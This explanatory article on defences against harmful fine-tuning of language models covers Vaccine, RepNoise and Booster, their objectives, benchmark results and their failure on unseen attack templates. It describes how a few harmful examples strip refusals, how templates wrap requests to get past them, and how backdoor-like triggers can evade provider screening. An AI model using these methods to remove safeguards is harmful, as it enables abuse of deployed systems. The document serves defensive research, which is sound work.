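# Alignment-stage defences against harmful fine-tuning (Vaccine, RepNoise, Booster) and their failure on unseen attack templates

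## What is harmful fine-tuning, and where does an alignment-stage defence act?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a safety-trained language model on data that contains harmful requests with compliant answers, which weakens or removes the model's refusals. The data may contain only a few harmful examples among hundreds of ordinary ones, and the person who supplies it may not know they are there. In an alignment-stage defence, the developer changes the safety training itself, before anyone else can fine-tune the model, to try to make refusals survive later fine-tuning. Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster, three methods from 2024, all work this way. They give some protection against attacks that resemble their own training data, but they have failed against harmful requests written in templates that were not in that data.

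### How a model gains refusals and loses them

A chatbot begins as a pre-trained model, a neural network that has learned to predict text from a huge corpus that includes harmful text. Its developer then gives it safety training, also called alignment. Plain safety training shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals until it reliably predicts the refusals. Papers in this field call this SFT and use it as their baseline. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to guide the training. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and trains the model in the same way for a narrower purpose. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on a thousand film reviews marked positive or negative so that it can classify new ones.

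The machinery is indifferent to content. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples, measures how badly the model predicts the desired answers (the loss), and moves the model's weights a little in the direction that reduces it:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η g(w_t)

Here w stands for the weights, η for the learning rate (the size of the step) and g for the gradient of the loss on that batch. If the batch includes a harmful request with a compliant answer, the step makes compliance more likely. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a safety-trained version of Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on purely harmful data. They tracked its harmful loss, which is the prediction error on compliant answers to harmful requests. That loss fell both on the training examples and on harmful examples the model had never seen. The model had apparently learned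 compliance in general, or something close to it, as well as the particular answers.

Refusals fade at the same time. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey from the same laboratory, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the alignment loss, which is the prediction error on the original refusals, rose with the share of harmful data in the fine-tuning set. Earlier evidence cited in *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced RepNoise, may explain why so little data has such a large effect. It suggests that safety mechanisms occupy a small proportion of a model's weights and suppress harmful abilities without removing them. If that is right, an attacker only needs to restore access to abilities the model gained in pre-training.

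Several groups demonstrated the problem in 2023. In the best-known of these studies, *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues broke the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. The model then complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for malware and hate speech.

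Fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusals too. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in its own tests of instruction-tuned models. It does not always happen. In the Booster experiments, a Llama2-7B model fine-tuned only on film reviews gave harmful answers to only 1.3% of test requests.

### Hosted services and released weights

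The options for defence depend on who controls the model once fine-tuning begins. In the hosted setting, a provider fine-tunes its own model on a customer's data and runs the result on its own servers. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, the user chooses only the data, while the provider chooses the training algorithm and its settings, may filter the uploaded data, and decides whether to deploy the model. They think careless users are more common than malicious ones, but suggest that a malicious user may want to frame the provider, since the harmful answers would come from the provider's servers.

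OpenAI is closing the kind of fine-tuning service that Qi and colleagues attacked in 2023. It shut self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026, narrowed access again on July 2, and will accept no new jobs after January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Other firms still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft (2026) extended its service in April to let customers train OpenAI's o4-mini in more than a dozen regions. Google lets customers tune Gemini models, and the start-up Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. According to The Decoder, Tinker launched with open models from Meta and Alibaba, and SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) dates its general release to December 2025.

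Providers screen fine-tuning jobs in different ways. According to OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. OpenAI also screens uploads. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, customers complain of "unsafe training file" errors on data they consider clean. According to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft scans the training data before the job starts, then questions the tuned model in a simulated conversation. Both checks look for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples and mentions no safety screen, though Google may run one without documenting it there.

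*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that such screens can miss an attack, because the attacker's dataset can look entirely innocuous and the tuned model can pass its evaluation, revealing dangerous abilities only when a trigger known to the attacker appears. In the academic work on alignment-stage defences, Huang and colleagues go further and assume that harmful and harmless examples in an upload cannot be told apart. Yet the harmful examples in their experiments are openly harmful, the kind a data filter is designed to catch. Their experiments therefore represent a hosted service whose filter is missing or has failed.

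When weights are released, an attacker can download the model and choose the data, learning rate and number of training steps, with no filter and no check on the result. An attacker with stolen weights has the same freedom. Rosati and colleagues formalise this setting. The attacker trains on a harmful dataset to minimise the loss on its compliant answers, and succeeds when a safety metric g, such as the average harmfulness of the model's answers, exceeds a threshold φ that the defender chose. A defence counts as viable if reaching the threshold takes more training steps than the attacker has the time or computing power to run, even if the attack remains possible in principle.

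The same model can be exposed to harmful fine-tuning through both public weights and a fine-tuning service. When Thinking Machines released its model Inkling in July 2026, it published the full weights on Hugging Face and immediately offered fine-tuning on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

### Where a defence can act

Researchers sort defences by when they intervene. A developer can clean the pre-training corpus so that the model never learns the harmful knowledge that fine-tuning could uncover, or strengthen the safety training, which is called the alignment stage. During fine-tuning, a provider can add safety examples, remove suspicious training examples or restrict how far the weights move. After fine-tuning, it can try to repair the model, and when the model is in use, it can run a moderation filter over requests and replies.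 Defences from fine-tuning onwards require control of the model, so a developer that releases the weights has to apply its defences before release.

A hosted provider could act at any of these points, and the main reason to choose the alignment stage is cost. The survey by Huang and colleagues points out that repeating the full safety training after every customer's job would cost too much. It might also spoil the customisation the customer paid for. Stronger safety training at the alignment stage is paid for once. In the Booster experiments, plain safety training of Llama2-7B took 0.54 hours, against 1.06 for Vaccine, 1.86 for Booster and 2.69 for RepNoise. Each later fine-tuning job took 0.10 hours regardless of the method. RepNoise's extra 2.15 hours equal about 21 such jobs, and a popular model may serve as the base for thousands.

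The comparison with defences that act during fine-tuning is less one-sided than it seems. Lisa, the one that Huang and colleagues measured, added no time to a job but needed about 5 gigabytes more graphics memory for every job.

A developer who defends a model during safety training has to anticipate the user's data before seeing it, whereas a filter or a repair step can use the data the user sent. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different phases and report that a defence built for one phase rarely generalises to attacks from another.

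### What a defence should achieve

Rosati and colleagues use four criteria they call immunization conditions, which Rosati and others proposed in an earlier paper. Below, M is the undefended model, M* is the defended model, and f measures how well a model does a harmless task.

- Resistance: the defence should maximise the number of training steps an attacker needs before g(M*) exceeds φ.
- Stability: before any attack, M* should be about as useful as M, so that f(M*) ≈ f(M) on a reference task.
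- Generalization: a defence built with one set of harmful examples, D_harm, should resist an attack that uses a different set, D′_harm, where the two sets do not overlap and both come from the same larger collection D_harmful.
- Trainability: harmless fine-tuning should work as well on M* as on M and take about as many steps.

The survey by Huang and colleagues keeps only two of these names, resistance and stability. It uses "stability" for performance on the user's task after fine-tuning, which is closer to what Rosati and colleagues call trainability.

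The generalization condition requires a defence to work on new samples of the same kind of data. It doesn't require the defence to cope with new kinds of attack, as the word suggests in ordinary speech. For example, a developer might build the defence with questions about burglary and poisoning, and then face an attacker who trains on questions about arson and fraud. If all these questions came from one collection and were written in one style, a defence that holds has satisfied the condition. Rosati and colleagues state this limit, claiming protection against unseen subsets of harm only where these come from the same distribution as the attack set.

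### The usual test

Most of the evidence comes from one experimental setup, which is based mostly on the BeaverTails dataset. Ji and colleagues released BeaverTails in 2023. It pairs harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers across 14 categories of harm, including animal abuse and violent crime. They also released a moderation model, a classifier that labels an answer harmful or harmless.

Huang and colleagues start from the version of Llama2-7B without safety training and do that training themselves. For the alignment stage they sample 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and, for defences that use them, another 5,000 with compliant answers. They then fine-tune the model as a user would. The default fine-tuning set has 1,000 examples and a poison ratio p of 0.1, so 100 are harmful requests with compliant answers from BeaverTails. The other 900 are ordinary task examples, often from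 SST2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Training makes 20 passes through the set in batches of ten, or 2,000 steps, and each batch includes one harmful example on average. Finally they give the tuned model 1,000 unseen BeaverTails requests. The harmful score is the percentage of its answers that the moderation model flags. Task accuracy on 872 held-out SST2 sentences measures how well the model learned the user's task.

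Both training stages use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources than training all the weights. LoRA keeps the original weight matrix W fixed, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds a multiple of their product BA to W. The rank, here 32, is the shorter dimension of B and A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

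With plain safety training and no further defence, the recipe gives these results:

| Poison ratio p | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score (%) | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| Task accuracy (%) | 81.5 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 92.9 |

Fifty harmful examples in a thousand are enough to make the model answer more than a fifth of the harmful requests. Accuracy on the customer's task, in the bottom row, is lowest with clean data, so a poisoned job gives the provider no sign of trouble there. The authors tentatively attribute the lower accuracy to the model being trained so heavily to refuse that it also refuses harmless prompts. The amount of data also matters. With the harmful share p held at 0.1, going from 500 to 2,500 examples raised the harmful score from 13.6 to 75.3.

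Rosati and colleagues consider models whose weights have been released, so they test a stronger attack. They fine-tune Llama2-7B-chat, which Meta had already safety-trained, on 1,000 or 10,000 BeaverTails examples, all of them harmful, at learning rates three to eight times higher than in the Booster experiments. They average a classifier's harmfulness rating over all answers, whereas Huang and colleagues count the answers flagged as harmful. The attack raised the undefended model's average from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. Because the attacks and the scoring differ, the two sets of results should not be compared directly.

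In both set-ups, BeaverTails supplies the defender's harmful examples for question answering, the attacker's examples, the test questions and the judge's training data. The experimenters keep the defender's and attacker's examples separate, as Huang and colleagues require in their survey, because a defence built with knowledge of the attack data would be meaningless. But separate samples from one source test generalization only in the narrow sense of the immunization conditions.

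### Attack templates

The harmful requests in this recipe ask for the harmful thing directly. People who want to get past a model's refusals often use an attack template instead, which is fixed wording placed around a harmful request to make the model more likely to comply. The template might cast the model in a fictional role or dictate how the answer must begin. It turns a request x into a longer text T(x) that asks for the same thing, and the same template can be used with any number of requests.

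Templates are familiar from jailbreaking, where a user tries to trick a finished model without training it. In harmful fine-tuning, the attacker can use the same template twice, first to wrap the harmful training examples and later to wrap new requests to the fine-tuned model. This takes no special access, because even a customer of a hosted service writes the text they upload. The attacker fine-tunes the model after the developer has finished the safety training, and so can choose an unseen template, one that did not appear in the alignment stage. The generalization condition does not rule this out. When D_harmful contains only direct requests, T(x) lies outside it, so a defence can meet all four conditions without ever being exposed to a template.

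## How does Vaccine train refusals to survive shifts in the model's activations?

Vaccine, the earliest of the three defences, uses the same data as plain safety training but changes how the model learns from it. While the model is learning to refuse, Vaccine disturbs its hidden activations, the vectors its layers compute for a given text, and trains it to refuse anyway. If this works, the refusals should also hold when harmful fine-tuning later disturbs the activations.

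### Harmful embedding drift

The idea for *Vaccine* came from measuring how fine-tuning changes a model's activations. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) gave Llama2-7B plain safety training, then fine-tuned it on film reviews mixed with different shares of harmful examples. After each run, they put the original safety data back through the model and measured the length of the difference vector between each attention layer's output before and after fine-tuning (attention layers combine information from different words). They called the effect harmful embedding drift, where "embedding" means a hidden activation.

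Drift, alignment loss and harmful score all rose with the poison ratio. The timing within a single run also roughly matched: drift began to climb at about step 1,000 and alignment loss after about step 1,500. Huang and colleagues conjecture that drift breaks the refusals, because a shifted activation "may no longer encode the right information of the input". Elsewhere in the paper they call drift the cause without hedging. But they inferred this from a correlation, and more harmful data could raise both drift and harmful score without one causing the other.

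Their explanation of where drift comes from is simple algebra. If an attention module turns an input x into W_l x, and fine-tuning changes the weights W_l by ΔW_l, the new output is

W_l x + ΔW_l x

and the second term is the drift. Harmless fine-tuning changes weights too, so it also causes drift.

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested the causal claim more directly by training Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples while penalising any movement of its activations away from those of the safe model. Between steps 120 and 480, the drift stayed near 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Training on film reviews without the penalty moved the activations further. The total size of the drift therefore cannot determine whether a model complies.

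The direction of the shift in activations might matter. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned a Llama-3.1 chat model on ten harmful examples and tracked the part of its activations that lies along directions associated with refusal. That part shrank as attacks succeeded more often. This is again a correlation, and it may not be general. Across many fine-tuned models, *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports only a weak link between how far the refusal direction had turned and how much the models' evaluation scores had dropped.

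### The objective

Plain safety training looks for weights w that make the alignment loss small. Vaccine looks for weights that keep it small under the worst disturbance of a limited size:

min_w max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} (1/N) Σ_i L( (f̃_L ∘ … ∘ f̃_1)(e_{i,0}), y_i )

where f̃_l(e_{l−1}) = f_l(e_{l−1}) + ε_l

e_{i,0} is the i-th harmful request converted into vectors, y_i is the refusal paired with it, N is the number of such pairs, and L outside the subscripts is the prediction error. The function f_l is layer l of the network, and ε_l is a vector added to that layer's output. These added vectors are stacked to form ε, whose length is at most ρ. The inner maximisation finds the ε that most increases the prediction error on the refusals, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the error under that ε.

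Finding the exact worst disturbance in a deep network would be slow, so Huang and colleagues use a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line near the current activations:

L(with ε) ≈ L(without ε) + Σ_l ε_l · g_l

The vector g_l is the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to the output of layer l. It gives the direction in which moving that output raises the loss fastest. Only the sum depends on ε. For a fixed total length, the sum is largest when ε points the same way as all the gradients stacked together, which gives each layer's perturbation:

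ε_l = ρ g_l / ‖g‖, with ‖g‖ = √(‖g_1‖² + … + ‖g_L‖²)

The denominator covers the whole network, so the layers share one perturbation budget. Suppose a model has two layers with gradient norms 3 and 4, and the budget is 2. The combined norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the first layer receives a perturbation of size 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and the second 2 × 4/5 = 1.6. Together these use the whole budget, since √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2. The predicted rise in the loss is 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10. Splitting the budget evenly would give each layer 1.41 and a predicted rise of 9.9, while giving it all to the second layer would produce a predicted rise of 8.

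The sharing is a design choice. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines Vaccine with Booster in a later method that divides each layer's gradient by its own norm, so both layers in the example would receive the full 2.

Vaccine's straight-line approximation is only reliable for small disturbances. Latent adversarial training, which another group developed at about the same time, has the same objective but searches for the disturbance in several steps instead of one. Huang and colleagues do not determine which approach better balances protection against computation.

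### One training step

Each step uses a small batch of safety data, five pairs in the original experiments, and runs it through the model twice.

In the first pass, Vaccine computes the alignment loss as usual and backpropagates to get the gradient g_l at each attention layer. It uses these gradients only to calculate the perturbations ε_l and does not update the weights.

In the second pass the same five pairs go through again, and this time the program adds ε_l to the output of each layer. Every layer after the first receives an input that is already disturbed and then has its own perturbation added. The program computes the loss under these conditions, works backwards to get a gradient g̃ for the weights, and updates them:

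w_{t+1} = w_t − η g̃_t

*Vaccine* updates the weights as in ordinary training, but with a different gradient. Its official code adds the perturbations through temporary hooks, which are functions attached to the layers, and removes the hooks at the end of each step. The next step computes new perturbations because the weights have changed. The finished model has no perturbations and runs at normal speed.

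Huang and colleagues train with LoRA. They merge the LoRA matrices from safety training into the model, then use a new pair for the user's fine-tuning. At a poison ratio of 0.1, Vaccine's harmful score was 48.9 with separate pairs, compared with 55.2 when both stages shared one pair. Using separate pairs helped plain safety training less, lowering its score from 58.2 to 55.7.

Vaccine trains only on harmful requests paired with refusals, 2,000 pairs from BeaverTails in these experiments. It uses no compliant answers, so it never computes the gradient that an attacker's training will follow. Instead, its perturbation simulates the attack with the shift that would most damage the known refusals, which may or may not resemble the shift that harmful fine-tuning causes. Vaccine therefore has lighter data requirements than RepNoise and Booster, which need harmful answers. The requests are all in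 direct form, placed inside a fixed, neutrally worded format that begins "Below is an instruction". The experimenters put the user's fine-tuning data in the same format.

Vaccine's two passes per training step take about twice as long as one. On an A100 graphics processor, a step with Llama2-7B took 0.73 seconds instead of 0.37, while memory use rose only from 38.45 to 38.57 gigabytes. Training for 50 epochs on 2,000 pairs in batches of five takes 20,000 steps, or about four hours instead of two.

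Huang and colleagues also tested a faster version of Vaccine that perturbs the activations only once every set number of steps. Perturbing once every 100 steps was almost as fast as plain safety training and gave a harmful score of 51.0, compared with 50.4 for full Vaccine and 59.2 for plain safety training. Perturbing once every 10,000 steps still gave a score of 53.2. If this test also ran for 20,000 steps, it perturbed the activations only about twice, and it is hard to see how that could lower the harmful score by six points. Some of the difference may be variation between runs.

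### Results on Llama2-7B

The main test resembles the film-review recipe from the Booster experiments, but it uses different safety data, several different settings, and 500 test requests instead of 1,000, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

| Poison ratio p | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, plain safety training (%) | 48.6 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
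| Harmful score, Vaccine (%) | 42.4 | 42.2 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 56.6 |
| Task accuracy, plain safety training (%) | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Task accuracy, Vaccine (%) | 92.6 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 95.0 |

Vaccine has the lower harmful score in every column. Its lead peaks at 9.8 points with 5% harmful data and shrinks to 3.4 points with 20%. Huang and colleagues argue that the higher ratio matters less in practice, because a provider's ordinary screening would be more likely to catch that much harmful data. Vaccine reduces task accuracy by less than two points, and doesn't reduce it at all at the highest ratio.

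These gains are relative to a weak starting point. Before any user fine-tuning, the Vaccine model gave harmful answers to 43.8% of the test requests. Fine-tuning with 10% harmful data raised that share by only 4.4 percentage points.

In the first column of the table, where there is no harmful data, Vaccine is already 6.2 points ahead, so most of its 7-point lead at p = 0.1 does not come from resisting harmful examples. Relative to that column, 20% harmful data raised the score by 11.4 points after plain safety training and by 14.2 after Vaccine. On these numbers, the Vaccine model started out somewhat safer and held up well against a small share of harmful data, but it resisted a large share no better than the ordinary model.

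The smaller differences could be noise. With 500 test requests and scores near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of requests alone. The Vaccine paper gives no error bars, on the grounds that consistent results across many settings serve the same purpose. The results are fairly consistent. Vaccine also beat plain safety training on two other models, OPT-2.7B (44.6 against 50.2) and Vicuna-7B (43.4 against 49.8), and on Llama2-7B with three other user tasks. It gained least on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the score fell from 68.4 to 65.0. The GSM8K runs used more examples and 50 training passes instead of 20. More data also weakened the protection on film reviews. With the poison ratio held at 0.05, going from 500 to 2,500 examples raised Vaccine's score from 41.4 to 55.4.

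The high starting point seems to come from the experimental set-up, not from Vaccine. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with an enriched version of the BeaverTails safety data and different training settings. After clean fine-tuning, plain safety training scored 1.0 and Vaccine 1.2. With 10% harmful data the scores were 30.9 and 23.8, and with 20% they were 71.9 and 45.7. Because the two models started almost level, this is better evidence that Vaccine resists harmful fine-tuning than anything in the original paper, though a model that answers almost half of harmful requests is still unsafe. On Llama-3.1-8B, Lu and colleagues measured a smaller benefit, with scores of 67.8 for plain safety training and 61.4 for Vaccine at p = 0.1.

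A low harmful score does not always mean that the model refuses. When the experimenters asked a fine-tuned Vaccine model how to play Russian roulette, it told them to download the game from the Russian developer's website, and the moderation model marked the answer harmless. Harmless answers that aren't refusals also explain why a Llama2-7B with no safety training, fine-tuned on clean film reviews, had a harmful score of only 34.2. It had learned to reply in single words, so it answered a question about making counterfeit money with "counterfeit".

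### Random noise and the size of the budget

The direction of the disturbance during training evidently matters, so Vaccine's first pass is useful. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding random Gaussian noise to the model instead. Vaccine with a budget of 2 had a harmful score of 49.0 and a task accuracy of 93.6, while noise with a variance of 0.005 did worse on both, at 56.0 and 73.8. Noise with a variance of 1 lowered the harmful score to 16.6, but accuracy fell to 46.6, which is worse than random guessing at whether a review is positive or negative.

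The size of the perturbation also matters. The next table shows results for different perturbation budgets at a poison ratio of 0.1. The last row gives the alignment loss at the end of the user's fine-tuning.

| Budget ρ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score (%) | 54.4 | 56.8 | 54.4 | 49.0 | 46.2 | 44.2 |
| Task accuracy (%) | 94.4 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 89.0 |
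| Alignment loss | 0.0437 | 0.0300 | 0.0075 | 0.0065 | 0.0071 | 0.0089 |

Budgets up to 1 do not lower the harmful score. Larger budgets lower it but also reduce accuracy, and going from 5 to 10 lowers the harmful score by 2 points and accuracy by 3.8. A large budget also makes the safety training harder to complete, since the model must learn its refusals under heavier disturbance. Li and colleagues list this sensitivity to the budget among the weaknesses of the approach and warn that a badly chosen value can make the defence fail.

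The bottom row fits poorly with the theory behind Vaccine. Raising the budget from 0.01 to 1 cut the final alignment loss by more than four-fifths but did not change the harmful score. The alignment loss is measured on the 2,000 refusals the model trained on, and the harmful score on requests it had never seen. At the higher budget, Vaccine preserved the trained refusals without making the model any more likely to refuse new requests, even ones from the same dataset and in the same direct form.

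Liu and colleagues found that perturbing only about the first 20 of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, rather than all of them, lowered the harmful score at p = 0.1 from 23.8 to 14.6. Their method, T-Vaccine, picks a few layers at random at each training step, favouring those with large gradients on harmful answers, and freezes the rest. It had a harmful score of 15.0 and cut memory use from 34.3 to 23.5 gigabytes. Unlike Vaccine, it needs a small set of harmful answers to choose the layers.

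## How does RepNoise try to remove harmful information from the model?

RepNoise, short for representation noising, tries to remove the model's underlying harmful abilities, whereas Vaccine only tries to make its refusals sturdier. RepNoise trains the model to predict harmful answers poorly and scrambles the hidden activations those answers produce, so that an attacker who downloads the weights has less harmful information to recover.

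### Why refusals come off so easily

RepNoise is based on the idea that ordinary safety training suppresses harmful abilities without erasing them. Rosati and colleagues cite a study that found fine-tuning mostly adds a thin wrapper over abilities the model already has. Li and colleagues likewise describe safety fine-tuning as relying on small, localised structures in the activations rather than on deep reorganisation.

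If so, more refusal training should not help, and it didn't in the RepNoise experiments. Rosati and colleagues trained Llama2-7B-chat on refusals to another 10,000 harmful questions, then attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples at their lowest learning rate. Its average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the chat model without the extra training after the same attack.

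### The three-part loss

RepNoise starts from a model that already refuses and trains it further on pairs of answers to the same harmful question, one compliant and one safe. BeaverTails supplied the compliant answers. For the safe ones, the experimenters put the questions to Llama2-7B-chat and kept the replies that a classifier judged harmless. The training minimises

L_RepNoise = ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent

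where α and β set the weight of the last two terms.

The stability term is the ordinary prediction error on harmless text. Keeping it low is meant to stop the other two terms from damaging the model. In the BeaverTails experiments, the harmless text consists of the safe answers, so this term preserves refusals directly and general ability only indirectly.

The ascent term is the harmful loss. It has a minus sign, so training increases it, making compliant answers less and less probable. The raw loss can grow until it dominates the other terms, so the program uses its logarithm, which reduces the term's influence on training as the loss rises.

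A model can satisfy these two terms by changing mainly its last layers, which turn activations into words, because that is enough to make harmful answers unlikely. The earlier layers may still compute everything needed for a harmful answer, so an attacker only has to repair the last ones. When Rosati and colleagues trained a model on these two terms alone, it had some protection against their weakest attack, with an average harmfulness of 0.26, but its harmfulness reached 0.64 to 0.77 under the other five. They also compared its weights, layer by layer, with those of a successfully attacked model. The differences were largest in the last layers, whereas for a model trained with RepNoise they were spread more evenly.

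The noise term is meant to change the earlier layers. It pushes the activations on harmful answers towards Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the activations had this distribution whatever the text, they would contain no information about the text, and later layers could not use them to produce a harmful answer.

### Measuring the distance to noise

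In the theory, the noise term is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Computing it requires the probability distribution of the activations, but the training program only has a sample of them. It therefore uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples directly. One common form is

MMD² = mean k(z, z′) + mean k(n, n′) − 2 mean k(z, n)

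Here z and z′ are activations, n and n′ are noise samples, and k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²) is a similarity that equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. RepNoise combines several such similarity functions. If the average similarity is 0.8 between activations, 0.3 between noise samples, and 0.1 between an activation and a noise sample, then MMD² is 0.8 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.9. If the activations come to have the same distribution as the noise, all three averages are 0.3 and MMD² is zero.

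The substitution weakens the guarantee, because a low MMD does not prove that the harmful information is gone. MMD compares a pooled batch of activations with noise, and the batch can look Gaussian as a whole while each text still has its own recognisable activations.

### One training step

At each step, the program takes a batch of eight pairs and computes the stability loss on the safe answers. It then runs the harmful answers through the model. At every layer, it applies the model's output head, the final component that turns activations into word predictions, to measure how well that layer's activations alone predict the harmful answer. It also draws fresh noise and computes the MMD between the noise and the layer's activations. Finally, it averages both quantities over the layers, combines them with the stability loss and updates the weights.

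The RepNoise program applies the ascent and noise terms only to the answer, not to the question. The model still has to understand a harmful request to refuse it, and adding noise to the question would conflict with the stability term, which trains on the same words.

The main defence used one pass through 10,000 pairs, with α = 1 and β = 0.001. In the formula above, β weights the ascent term, but the paper's step-by-step algorithm swaps the two symbols, so β weights the noise term instead. The appendices use both conventions. Anyone reimplementing RepNoise from the paper therefore has to guess which term should have a thousand times more weight.

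Every part of RepNoise seems necessary. Without the ascent term, average harmfulness was 0.74 to 0.77 in three test attacks, worse than with no defence. Without the noise term, the model withstood the weakest attack (0.08) but not the strongest (0.71). When the noise term was kept but the harmful loss was applied only at the end of the network, harmfulness was 0.38 to 0.69, so the noise term alone does not produce a deep defence.

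### The transition-probability argument

The theory behind RepNoise comes from work on transfer learning, which reuses a model trained on one task for another. Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, treated training as a partly random walk across a landscape whose height is the loss. They derived the probability of getting from one set of weights to another in a given time. Rosati and colleagues apply this to an attacker who starts at the released weights w₀ and wants to reach weights w* with a low harmful loss L. Their simplified version is

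p ≈ e^{−[L(w*) − L(w₀)]} × ∫ e^{−∫ ∇L(w_t) dt} dw

The first factor, the static potential, compares the loss at the start and the end. The second, reachability, adds up the possible paths between them and gives less weight to paths with large gradients.

Rosati and colleagues argue that a defender can lower this probability by reducing the mutual information between harmful text and the activations it produces. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. Activations cannot pass on more information about the text than they contain, so removing that information also limits what the model can use to predict harmful answers. The harmful loss then rises, which they argue puts the attacker further from the goal and makes the gradients along the way larger, so both factors shrink.

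The derivation relies on several approximations. Rosati and colleagues drop the randomness of training from the formula. They also set to zero a term that depends on the curvature of the loss landscape, though they acknowledge that it might play a major role. The theorem they borrow shows that a higher loss means less information, and their proof assumes that the reverse also holds. In their conference slides, they list as a limitation that RepNoise does not minimise the transition probability optimally.

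Raising the starting loss also seems to increase the first factor, which is a problem for the defender because it makes reaching w* more probable. Suppose the loss at w* is 1. If the defender raises the starting loss from 2 to 4, the factor grows from e¹, or about 2.7, to e³, or about 20. Achille and colleagues read their formula this way, warning that even a large drop in loss will not help if no probable path exists. Any protection would therefore have to come from the second factor and outweigh the increase in the first.

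A later paper by RepNoise's lead author undermines the central step. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can contain no information about a task and still relearn it immediately. In its example, the model has a single weight, a, and outputs aX, where the input X is either +1 or −1 and the right answer is X. At a = 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about X. But the loss is ½(a − 1)², whose gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1 and brings the loss to zero.

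They found something similar in BERT-Tiny, a small language model. They first pushed its activations for two categories of news story towards unrelated vectors, an intervention similar to RepNoise. In one run, the model then needed 280 steps to relearn the categories. Rescaling some of its attention weights, without changing any output, cut this to 25 steps. Rosati and colleagues conclude that removing information may still slow an attacker, but that any guarantee also needs constraints on how training proceeds. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) state in another paper, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, that no existing method for making a model resist training comes with theoretical guarantees, so the case for RepNoise rests on its experiments.

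### Resistance to attacks from the same dataset

In the main experiment, Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama2-7B-chat with two amounts of purely harmful BeaverTails data at three learning rates. A classifier trained on about 330,000 labelled BeaverTails pairs then rated the answers to 300 test questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The results are averages of these ratings, whereas a harmful score is the percentage of answers classed as harmful. An average of 0.12 therefore does not mean that 12% of the answers were harmful. For example, if every answer were rated 0.45, the average would be 0.45, but a harmful score with a cut-off at one half would be zero.

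| Average harmfulness by attack (learning rate, examples) | No defence | Vaccine (ρ = 10) | Stability and ascent terms only | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
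| 8 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

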